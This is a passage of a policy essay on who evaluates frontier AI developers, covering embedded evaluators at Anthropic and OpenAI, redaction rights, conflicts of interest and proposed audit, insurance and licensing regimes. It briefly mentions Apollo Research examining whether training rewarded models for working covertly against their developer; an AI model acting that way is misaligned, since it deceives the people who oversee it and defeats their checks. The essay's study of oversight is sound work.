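Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic had given the METR team equipment and workspace. A Ukrainian report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), adds that METR's access roughly matches that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that the company encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues. Under the terms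 it describes, Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how it builds its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

These terms were a real change. Anthropic had engaged three METR staff under the old ones. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that the company could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Still, a writer who knows that the subject of a report can suppress it has a reason to be careful, even if the subject never does.

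On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine, among other things, whether training has rewarded models for working covertly against their developer. METR is examining OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its results, and will set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire studies models' internal workings and will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looks a lot like contract work.

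OpenAI is giving these groups "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each assessment needs. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that this isn't the employee-level access Altman promised. He also notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord without mentioning Altman's pledge. His reading seems right, although OpenAI calls this a first phase and may widen access later.

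| Assessment | Evaluators and time | Developer's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's report on four companies | Remote tests and private information, February to March 2026 | Could withdraw silently or redact non-public information, but not approve the text |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Six days, July and August 2026 | Could redact non-public information beyond an agreed description |
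| METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment report | One internal document, published October 2026 | Could veto the review or redact any of it |
| METR's study of AI-assisted research at Anthropic | About 2.5 full-time staff for eleven weeks, August to October 2026 | Could redact any non-public information, but METR could say so |
| Anthropic's terms for METR | Six staff, announced October 2026 | No veto; redactions only in fixed categories |
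| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, announced November 2026 | Can request redactions of confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

Over the year, evaluators gained more time inside the companies and more freedom to publish. The companies have kept the power to redact in every version of the arrangement, and one report showed how much redaction can remove.

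### A finding without most of its evidence

On 5 November METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its staff spent the equivalent of about 27 full-time weeks on it, compared with three on the March pilot. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing power, staffing and AI use. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were highly uncertain, and wouldn't have been surprised if the figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

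METR had the same kind of discretion in measuring progress as a developer has in its own tests. On an index of benchmark scores, Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. METR published both figures and two possible explanations for the difference.

The evaluators endorsed only some of their host's conclusions. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

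They could also compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) focuses on this difference. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but less than twofold. In the private version, its best estimate was just below two, and it considered a figure above two plausible, though it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic's public statement was accurate, but only someone with access to both versions could have noticed how much doubt it left out. This comparison is probably the best evidence so far that embedding outside evaluators works.

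But readers have to take much of the study on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic told METR that the redacted information was confidential and could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

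A committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the full report or the missing information. She wrote, "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work."

The study had begun in August, and METR described a right to redact anything non-public. The October terms are narrower, so future reports may show more. But Amodei's proposal would let a developer redact commercially sensitive information, and commercial sensitivity was White's reason for refusing the committee. Almost anything important about how a leading developer does its research is commercially sensitive, so even this narrower category could cover most of the evidence.

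Weeks before the study came out, a METR staff member writing in a personal capacity argued that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that outside scientists can judge the evaluators too (Cotra, 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). If a team announces only a verdict, nobody can tell whether it investigated well, and a company can more easily get away with choosing a friendly team. Cotra thought the report on the Hugging Face incident had come fairly close to this standard, even though it left out the prompts and code behind its analysis. The November study fell well short of it, more because of Anthropic's choice than METR's. When outsiders can't check the evidence, their trust depends on who the evaluators are and what ties they have.

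### The evaluators' own rules

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve evaluation organisations, has written rules about such ties. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, the standard, AEF-1, dates from 4 December 2025, and Transluce founded and chairs the Forum. Transluce therefore leads the work on rules for independent evaluators and is now also one of OpenAI's assessors. Professions often write their own codes of ethics, and their members know where the pressure comes from, but they also have an interest in rules they can meet.

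The AI Evaluator Forum added conditions for embedded work in an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which had more than 100 signatories when it appeared in September. The standard and the letter together cover four subjects.

Clause 2.2 of AEF-1 bars the company under evaluation from having organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and clause 2.4(3) requires evaluators to disclose shareholdings. The letter's signatories went further and said AI companies should not own or govern an embedded evaluator or have other significant business with it. They also said that no payment or reward should depend on the findings, which leaves room for a flat fee.

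On employment, clause 2.4(5) has evaluators state whether anyone on the team simultaneously works for the developer or one of its direct competitors.

The signatories want evaluators to have full control over what they write. They also want companies to bring in several organisations and let them say where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff. This would make it harder for a developer to rely on a single favourable evaluation.

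Clause 2.4 requires evaluators to clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest. The letter extends disclosure to methods, findings, the kind of access the evaluators had and the broader terms of the evaluation.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 is full of loopholes despite being about 19 pages long. The most obvious is the word "simultaneously", which lets an evaluator truthfully answer no even if they left the developer last month, have just finished consulting for it or are considering a job offer from it. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by contrast, counts competing interests from the 48 months before submission.

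One of the evaluators in METR's November study of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job, but the team answered no to the checklist's question about simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman's source for the talks is METR's own disclosures in the study, so METR told readers more than the checklist required. Another researcher left OpenAI for METR and worked on the report that covered OpenAI and three other companies. According to Bak-Coleman, the report's checklist did not mention the earlier job.

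Another loophole is that Clause 2.2 bars control by the company under evaluation but not by its rivals, which may want a harsh report. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. If Anthropic still has its shares, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose them but would not bar it from assessing OpenAI. Nothing public shows that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

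Bak-Coleman also finds the standard weak on relatives, friends and colleagues, and on donors with shares in AI companies. In his invented example, a man gives his sister his shares in the AI company they founded, leaves to set up an evaluation group with their father's money, and then assesses her company while she offers him a job. He says no specific question in the checklist would catch any of this. His most difficult objection is that a standard can't remove an evaluator's hope of being invited back, because the developer still chooses its evaluators.

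### Friends and funders

SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter about AI, made a broader attack four days after Altman's pledge. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) flatly answers no.

Part of the argument concerns friendships between evaluators and employees of AI companies. METR has said that some of its staff have strong social ties to such employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from examining Anthropic.

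METR takes no money from AI companies for its work, but it accepts free tokens, the units in which developers sell the use of their models. Gyges estimates that these are worth millions of dollars. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, which received money from the foundation now called Coefficient Giving. The foundation's main funders have invested in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. METR has mostly cut its direct tie to the foundation, but it recently received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that the foundation had funded. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to end up at METR, but admits having no proof.

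Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, finds the same pattern across the Forum's members. Wealthy people invest in AI companies and fund charities that support evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators had similar links to the oil industry.

Some of these ties are more worrying than others. Under the Australian bias test, an objector has to explain how an interest might lead to an unfair decision. For the RAND grant, that explanation takes several steps. Donors with shares in Anthropic would have to want a mild report, METR would have to know or guess this, and it would have to influence METR even though the grant passed through another institution. Some of these donors give money because they fear that AI could cause a catastrophe, which could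 make them prefer a harsh report. Free tokens that METR uses to analyse Anthropic's data are more like a desk in the office than a fee, though tokens for METR's other research are a real benefit. The job talks need much less explanation, because that evaluator personally stood to gain from Anthropic's goodwill.

METR's staff test a possible conflict by writing down its full details and asking whether a reasonable person outside METR would have "materially less trust in the assessment" after reading them. Bak-Coleman thinks METR's wider network of ties would fail this test. The test is sensible and quite close to the fair-minded observer test that courts use. It also shares a weakness with judges' rulings on their own bias, since METR decides what the reasonable person would think.

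Gyges has two further objections that would apply even if METR had no friends or funders in common with Anthropic. METR has about 35 employees, few of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic has thousands. Anthropic can also end the arrangement whenever it likes. Gyges is plainly right about this second point. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks, but those supervisors work for the government, and a bank can't remove them. Expelling METR after an unfavourable report would draw some criticism, because Anthropic's pledge was public. That gives METR some protection, though far less than a judge or a bank supervisor has.

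### Why supporters would not exclude everyone with ties

The main reply to these criticisms is that too few people can do the work. Charnock and colleagues argue that barring anyone with an earlier connection to a major developer would be impractical and undesirable. An evaluator may need as much expertise as a developer's senior alignment researchers to judge whether today's alignment methods will still work on more capable models. Many people with that expertise presumably gained it at a developer. A strict rule could leave the job to people who have no ties to developers but lack the expertise to notice when a company is misleading them or itself.

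Supporters of embedding evaluators would disclose and manage conflicts of interest rather than exclude evaluators who have them. Evaluation groups with enough people could rotate staff between assessments, and smaller groups could have colleagues who don't work at the developer review the findings. These measures are less disruptive than exclusion, but the evaluator has to enforce them on itself.

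Scarcity is a strong argument against barring everyone who once worked at OpenAI or Anthropic, but a weak one for letting someone assess a company while discussing a job there. An evaluator could take that person off the assessment, or the person could postpone the talks. In *Isbester*, the High Court of Australia made a similar distinction when it objected to one council officer's place on the panel but left the council free to use the procedure again. Scarcity would excuse the overlap only if nobody else could do that person's part of the work.

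Scarcity also doesn't make companies take evaluators' findings into account. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published nearly seven weeks before Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" without enough access and resources, or if developers give the findings little weight in their decisions.

### What staff can tell evaluators

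Evaluators learn much of what they need by talking with staff. People who build and run safety systems know things that nobody has written down, and they may tell an outside evaluator about worries they haven't raised with their managers. But Charnock and colleagues warn that employees may censor themselves around evaluators or move sensitive discussions elsewhere. Employees who fear for their jobs have a reason to do so.

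OpenAI's November terms, as Mowshowitz quotes them, let Apollo publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule guards against publishing rumors as fact, but it also gives OpenAI some control over evidence that only its staff can supply. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the November terms unacceptable.

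Charnock and colleagues want contracts to protect evaluators who report serious safety risks or wrongdoing to the authorities. An employee who tells an evaluator too much would still have only whistleblowing law and the employer's policies for protection.

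## The case for taking the choice of evaluator away from the developer

METR, Apollo Research and the other embedded evaluators work at a developer's invitation. Some critics conclude that an evaluator is not independent if the developer picks it, pays it or can dismiss it, even if its staff are honest. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* states the objection in its title.

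The court cases support this view. In *Caperton*, a litigant helped to choose the judge; in *Ward*, the mayor's village depended on revenue from the fines he imposed; and in *Findlay*, one officer could dissolve the court-martial. The courts did not require proof that anyone had acted unfairly.

Supporters also point to other industries. A commentary in Fortune (2026) notes that Boeing does not decide alone whether its aircraft may fly, and that public companies do not decide whether their own accounts deserve a clean audit. This is a good argument against letting the developer make the final decision, but it does not address who picks the examiner. Public companies hire and pay their auditors, and developers would do the same under the FRONTIER Act, the bill in Congress that the commentary supports.

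Reformers have proposed four main ways to reduce the developer's control over evaluation: licensed private verifiers, graded audits, compulsory insurance and state testing. Some would reduce that control much more than others.

### Licensed private verifiers

Under the most popular proposal, the government sets the safety outcomes it wants and licenses independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that check developers against those outcomes. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the idea as "regulatory markets", in which developers must buy oversight from private regulators that the government licenses and holds to account. The policy analyst Dean Ball has argued for a version he calls "private governance", which the nonprofit Fathom turned into model legislation. According to the Institute for Law & AI, supporters think legislators understand AI less well than developers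 do and write rules that soon go out of date. They argue that private verifiers are closer to the technology and that competition should push them to keep improving their methods.

Fathom says in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that its model makes the builder, the tester and the standard-setter three separate entities. But developers opt in to Fathom's model, to earn a trusted label and clearer legal protection, so a developer that expects to fail the check can decline it. Hadfield's model requires developers to buy oversight from someone.

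The main weakness of both versions is that verifiers compete for developers' business, and a developer may prefer a lenient one. Credit ratings had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate the securities they sold, and could go to another agency if the first didn't give them the top grade. The agencies had official status and investors relied on their grades, but many of the top-rated securities contained risky mortgages. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, use this history to argue that licensing verifiers isn't enough if a developer can still shop around for one.

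The proposal would separate paying for an evaluation from choosing the evaluator. A law would require companies to pay fees into a common fund. One body would decide which organisations qualify as IVOs, and a separately governed fund administrator would hire them. IVOs would bid for each job with a plan specifying the system version, the question, the methods and the evidence they need. An allocation committee would judge the bids on competence and security before comparing their costs. The company could object that an IVO had a conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but it couldn't pick a replacement.

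The fund would pay the IVO as it completed agreed stages of the work, whatever the IVO found. It would keep a reserve for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto. If a company refused to hand something over, an arbitrator would make a binding decision. An IVO could also report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a company couldn't pass by hiding the problem.

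This plan deals with shopping for a favorable evaluator more thoroughly than any of the others, but its precedents are weaker than they look. Kalkar and colleagues cite the fees that support the PCAOB, the board that inspects company auditors, but each company still hires and pays its own audit firm. The fees that drug companies pay towards the US Food and Drug Administration's review of their trials are a closer match, but those reviewers work for the government. Researchers have tried random assignment and central payment with pollution auditors, though not with evaluators of AI.

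The fund would also make IVOs depend on its administrator for their next job. That helps only if the administrator wants accurate reports, so the people who appoint the administrator would hold much of the power that developers had lost. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that many of the necessary bodies don't exist yet. Two of their employers, the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation and Humane Intelligence, may also have an interest in a larger role for outside evaluators.

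### Audits that state how much they prove

Brundage and colleagues put more emphasis on what an audit can establish. They propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much an auditor had to take on trust. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on information from the company and mostly draw conclusions about a particular system, while at the higher levels they assume less and examine the whole organisation. At level 4, they could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

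Suppose a company claims it monitors every AI agent its staff use. In a low-level audit, the auditor might test one agent and read the company's description of the monitor. In a higher-level audit, the auditor would pick its own sample of records, interview the engineers and look for agents the company had left off its list. Both audits might find no problem, but the second would be much stronger evidence for the company's claim.

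Brundage and colleagues describe level 1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a minimum for all developers of the most capable ("frontier") models. They want the leading companies to reach level 2 soon, where auditors would see more private information and rely less on the companies' statements. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At every level, an audit's conclusions would lapse when the facts behind them changed, such as after a model update.

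This design leaves companies with more power over appointments than a common fund would, because they could still hire their auditors, though on standard terms. The main new check would be an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The government would have final approval of its standards.

Qualified auditors are scarce, whoever hires them. Kalkar and colleagues warn that many of them also think about AI risk in similar ways, so an auditor from a different organisation may not offer a different view. A legal duty to get an audit could worsen the shortage at first, because companies would need auditors faster than anyone could train them.

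The usual reply is that auditors will appear once there is steady work for them. Brundage and colleagues would let organisations combine their expertise or subcontract parts of an audit. Kalkar and colleagues would license an IVO only for the kinds of work it can do, so a specialist in classroom tutors wouldn't have to know about hacking. They would also test evaluators by slipping simulated cases into their ordinary work. These measures should help, but none will quickly produce people who understand how a leading developer trains its models.

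Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's policy chief, now runs AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits. He told Fortune (2026) that business customers might demand audits before they buy AI models, and the article suggests that insurers or investors could also require them. AVERI's funders include Fathom and the AI Underwriting Company, and it has taken donations from current and former employees of frontier AI companies, though not from executives. Some of these backers may have a stake in which design is adopted.

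### Making insurers bear the loss

The Institute for Law & AI proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance instead. The developer would still choose its insurer and pay the premium, so it could still look for a lenient one. But an insurer that overlooked a danger would have to pay for some of the harm, whereas a lenient IVO might lose only its reputation or licence.

The case for insurance builds on the case for liability. The Institute for Law & AI's comments on a California policy report, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), argued that liability rises automatically with risk and lets developers find the cheapest way to reduce it. Insurance adds another party with a reason to check that risk. Another post from the Institute, whose author works for an AI insurance start-up, uses the example of fire. A homeowner who fireproofs a house also protects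 the neighbours but isn't rewarded for protecting them. A company that insures the whole street gains from every fire it prevents, so it has more reason to invest in safety. Similarly, an insurer that covered several developers might pay for safety research that no single developer would fund.

Insurers usually set prices from records of past losses, and there has been no AI catastrophe to learn from. Suppose the industry has had 20 developer-years without one. If the true risk is 1 in 1,000 per developer each year, the chance of that record is about 98%. If the risk is ten times higher, the chance is still about 82%. An insurer therefore learns little from the record about which estimate is right, although the higher one implies a premium ten times as large.

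Models of the risk can't yet fill this gap. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) finds no consensus on the best methods. Engineers can list most of the ways a nuclear reactor might fail, but a general-purpose AI system can fail in ways that nobody has specified. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* adds that insurers can't see which models their customers run or whether the promised controls exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers had mostly learned to price the risk rather than verify their customers' security.

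Limits on liability are a more basic problem. Suppose a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm, which makes the expected harm $1 billion a year. A developer with $20 billion in assets can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is $20 million a year. If its policy pays out at most $1 billion, the insurer's expected loss is $1 million a year. A safeguard that cost $50 million a year and halved the risk would spare the public $500 million of expected harm annually, but it would save the insurer $500,000, so the insurer would have little reason to insist on it.

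One reply, suggested in AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, is to raise more money through catastrophe bonds, whose investors put up cash in advance and can lose it if a defined disaster occurs. Regulators could require a minimum amount before licensing a developer, much as they require cover for nuclear plants. This would give more people a reason to study the risk, but the largest possible losses would still exceed any realistic cover. Insurance therefore seems better suited to frequent, moderate harms than to catastrophes. It could also support the other designs, because an insurer that can't observe a developer's internal work has a reason to send in its own auditor.

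### Testing by the state

A government can also do the testing itself. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and is publicly funded. Developers don't pay it and can't dismiss its staff, and its tests have found serious faults, including one in GPT-5.5's safeguards. But it has no general legal power to make developers hand over their models, so it depends on their cooperation.

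The institute also depends on ministers. In 2025 they changed its name from the AI Safety Institute and shifted its focus towards security and crime. Its parent department promotes investment in AI and has signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI about using AI in public services. A harsh finding about one of these companies could embarrass the department that pays the testers.

A government can be a developer's opponent as well as its customer. The Next Web reports in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) that Anthropic wanted assurances that the US government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

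Courts have disagreed about whether the government acted lawfully in designating Anthropic a supply chain risk. In August, a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation, which was made under a different law. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

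The dispute shows why people might suspect a government evaluation of bias. It isn't evidence that an evaluation was biased, because the Pentagon was not evaluating Claude's safety as a testing institute would. But if another department of the same government announced next month that Anthropic's newest model was too dangerous to release, a fair-minded observer could wonder whether the dispute had influenced the finding. The observer might also doubt a favourable finding about a developer whose models the military relied on and whose terms it liked.

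Defenders of state testing can reply that no other evaluator is both free of the developer's money and able to see secret intelligence about weapons. Governments could reduce the conflict by giving the head of the institute a fixed term, separating the institute from the departments that buy or promote AI, and publishing its methods. Judges are also part of the state, and they regularly rule against governments because they have similar protection. Kalkar and colleagues would go further and consider a private oversight body, which could be safer from political shifts and budget cuts.

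| Design | Who appoints the evaluator | Who pays | Who sets the standard | Who can remove the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed IVO | Developer, from those with a licence | Developer | Government sets the outcomes; the IVO proposes methods | Developer can switch; government can revoke the licence |
| IVO paid from a common fund | Fund's allocation committee | Companies, through compulsory fees | Lawmakers choose the risks; a standards body sets minimum methods | Oversight body |
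| Graded audit | Company, on standard terms | Company, until someone finds a better way | Oversight body, with government approval | Company, within limits on shopping; oversight body can revoke accreditation |
| Compulsory insurance | Developer picks the insurer, which may send inspectors | Developer, through the premium | Insurer, above a legal minimum of cover | Developer can change insurer |
| State institute | Government | Taxpayers | Institute or ministers | Ministers |

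Only the common fund and the state institute take the choice of evaluator away from the developer. In every design, someone still has to set the standard, and developers can try to influence it. Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic has offered Congress a draft bill under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk of catastrophe, with 50 or more deaths or $1 billion of damage. Under such a standard, even an entirely independent evaluator could have to ignore most of the harm that AI does.

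### What the law requires

Illinois has gone furthest among the American states. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) as the first American law to require independent safety audits of frontier developers. The act passed the House by 110 to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

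Under the Act, from 2028, a developer of frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue must each year hire an outside auditor who knows about the safety of such models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation of the Act's main duties and up to $3 million for later ones.

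The developer still picks the auditor, and the audit mainly checks whether the developer has followed its own safety framework, a published document on how it handles catastrophic risks. Suppose the developer commits in its framework to testing each model's hacking ability with one attempt per network, and does so. The auditor can report full compliance even if one attempt is far too few. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Fathom commentary in the Washington Examiner, distinguishes this kind of audit from an independent "crash test" of the product.

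Neither California nor New York requires the annual audit that Illinois does, according to Morrison Foerster. California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose whether outside evaluators took part in their assessments of catastrophic risk, according to the law firm ZwillGen. A developer may report that none did. The text of New York's amended RAISE Act published by the New York State Senate has sections on transparency and reporting, but none with a heading about audits.

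California also enacted a law about IVOs, SB 813, in September 2026, according to Kalkar and colleagues. It lets a state agency designate organisations that show expertise, independence and documented methods, but no developer has to use one. The Institute for Law & AI had earlier written that SB 813 had failed, but it was describing a version that would have shielded certified developers from some lawsuits. Kalkar and colleagues mention no such shield in the enacted law. Connecticut has a pilot programme for up to five IVOs, whose certification may help a company defend itself in court.

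The European Union's AI Act has imposed safety duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models since August 2025, and a voluntary Code of Practice gives them one way to comply. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to test their own models and also to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate them. They can skip the outside evaluation if the new model is at least about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they searched early and could not appoint a qualified evaluator. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they judge the risk.

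Both exceptions rely heavily on the developer, which makes the initial comparison with the earlier, safer model and conducts the search. The exception for a failed search resembles the legal rule of necessity, and a developer could again help create the necessity by offering evaluators poor terms or too little time.

The FRONTIER Act would create the strictest American regime. A Republican and a Democrat introduced it in the House in July 2026, and it was still a bill when Kalkar and colleagues surveyed the law in October. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill has two upper tiers of developers. Developers that spend at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and have more than $50 million in revenue would need an annual audit much like the one in Illinois. Those that spend at least $10 billion and have more than $5 billion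 in revenue would also have to retain a licensed IVO.

The IVO would judge whether the developer's safety measures were adequate, not only whether it had kept its promises. Under the bill text published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the IVO would report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften it first. An official could review redactions that looked too broad. If the IVO found an imminent risk of catastrophe, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model. The developer could ask for a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could also go to court.

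The developer would choose its IVO, however, and the bill's section on verification doesn't stop the developer from switching to another. A new Under Secretary of Commerce could discourage leniency by revoking IVOs' licences, including when models an IVO had verified turned out not to be safe enough. But the bill would protect IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims or their families could sue only for death or serious injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. IVOs would therefore face little of the threat of lawsuits that is supposed to help keep company auditors honest.

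IVOs may also be scarce under the bill, which would require developers to hire one starting a year after the government had licensed one with room for a client. With only one or two IVOs, developers would have less chance to shop around, but the government might hesitate to revoke a licence if that would leave them with nobody to hire. The bill would also displace state laws on the same subject, including Illinois's audit requirement, possibly before the first audit there had taken place.

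None of these laws and proposals routinely lets someone other than the developer choose the evaluator. The FRONTIER Act comes closest, as it would let the Under Secretary order extra assessments, for example to check an earlier finding.

### Who controls the computers

Even if a government appointed the evaluators, they would still need the model, computers to run it on and records of how the company uses it, and the developer usually controls all three. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to examine this problem, called PAAI, for power, access, adequacy and independence.

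PAAI distinguishes design authority, which is control over what to test, how to score it and how to report it, from infrastructure authority, which is control over computing power, data, funding and access to models. The framework also covers the terms on which evaluators can use these resources, and whether the resulting evaluation is rigorous and suits the place where people will use the AI. Evaluators are independent if they can choose, run and repeat their tests, publish the results and continue their work without anyone else's approval.

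Adan and colleagues applied these questions to twelve projects that evaluated AI for African languages, users or institutions between 2022 and 2025. In four, African participants at most shared in the design and had no control over the infrastructure. In five, they led the design but either depended on others to run models or ran none. In the other three, they led the design and controlled at least part of the infrastructure.

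One of the middle five was Uhura, a set of questions that an African research community designed to test models in several African languages. The researchers ran OpenAI's and Anthropic's models over the internet, partly with free credits from OpenAI. They could choose the questions, but they couldn't look inside the models and had no documented right to continued access. Adan and colleagues rated the researchers' independence as partial.

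Only two projects earned a high rating: Sunbird AI, a Ugandan group that had a grant to pay for its computing, and SAfriSenti, a South African team that used its university's machines and some rented ones. No project rose above partial independence through control of the design alone. This result partly follows from the definitions, since Adan and colleagues count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. Twelve projects are also too few for firm conclusions. But the cases do show that an evaluator can control all the questions in a test and still be unable to run it again the next year.

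Hospitals in five African countries supplied scans for a study of AI in pregnancy ultrasound, but they lacked authority over the study and the specialist staff to run it. A lack of powerful computers wasn't the obstacle in this case, since researchers in Barcelona ran the study on a single consumer-grade graphics card.

To see whether this was only a problem of poverty, Adan and colleagues also examined three joint exercises by an international network of government AI institutes. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya's institute moved from labelling answers in Kiswahili to designing new tests on fraud and phishing, but the published reports don't show Kenya or Canada running a model in any exercise. It's impossible to tell from the documents whether either country wanted to, since the countries may have agreed to specialise.

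Control of the tools may have affected the results. In the exercise that included Kenya's fraud tests, the automated graders were least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's staff were well placed to notice mistakes in Kiswahili, but the scoring relied on tools that the lead institutes had built. The records don't prove that a different division of work would have prevented the errors.

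A developer has a stronger motive to use such control than a friendly foreign institute does. If a government appoints the evaluator but the developer still runs the test, the appointment protects the evaluator's judgement but not the evidence. In the test where a model tries to break into 50 simulated networks, for example, the evaluator might choose the networks and the pass mark. If the developer's staff then run the test and report that the model broke into 12, the evaluator has little way of knowing whether they used the newest version of the model or gave it good enough tools.

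Even a public auditor with legal authority can run into this problem. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's unemployment agency relied on an outside company, FAST Enterprises, for data about the automated system it used. When the state's auditor general asked for data, the agency did not provide all of it on time, which delayed the audits.

A legal right of access would remove the developer's freedom to withdraw access when it dislikes the findings, which is one of the main features of dependence in Adan and colleagues' framework. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to give IVOs prompt access to unredacted records, staff and systems, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for refusing. The IVO would have to report any important limits on what it could see. Access alone wouldn't prove that the records are complete, which auditors could establish with confidence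 only at Brundage and colleagues' highest level of assurance.

Evaluators need to be able to run the tests themselves, confirm which version they are testing, keep the results and repeat the work later, more than they need to own the computers. METR gained some of this access at Anthropic, but only because Anthropic invited it. An evaluator appointed by a government or a common fund would have a more secure position, but would need at least the same access to make use of it.

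## Do ties to the overseen party change what an evaluator reports?

Taking the choice of evaluator away from developers would be expensive, and is worth doing only if ties to a developer change what evaluators report. The bias cases don't show whether they do, because courts rule on whether a situation looks biased. Researchers can find out only if they know what the evaluator should have reported, which they rarely do. The best evidence comes from factories in India.

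### An experiment on who pays the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories likely to cause heavy pollution must pay a private firm to audit their emissions every year. As safeguards, the rules barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and let the regulator strike off firms that filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than the cost of taking and analysing the samples, so some auditors were probably not taking them.

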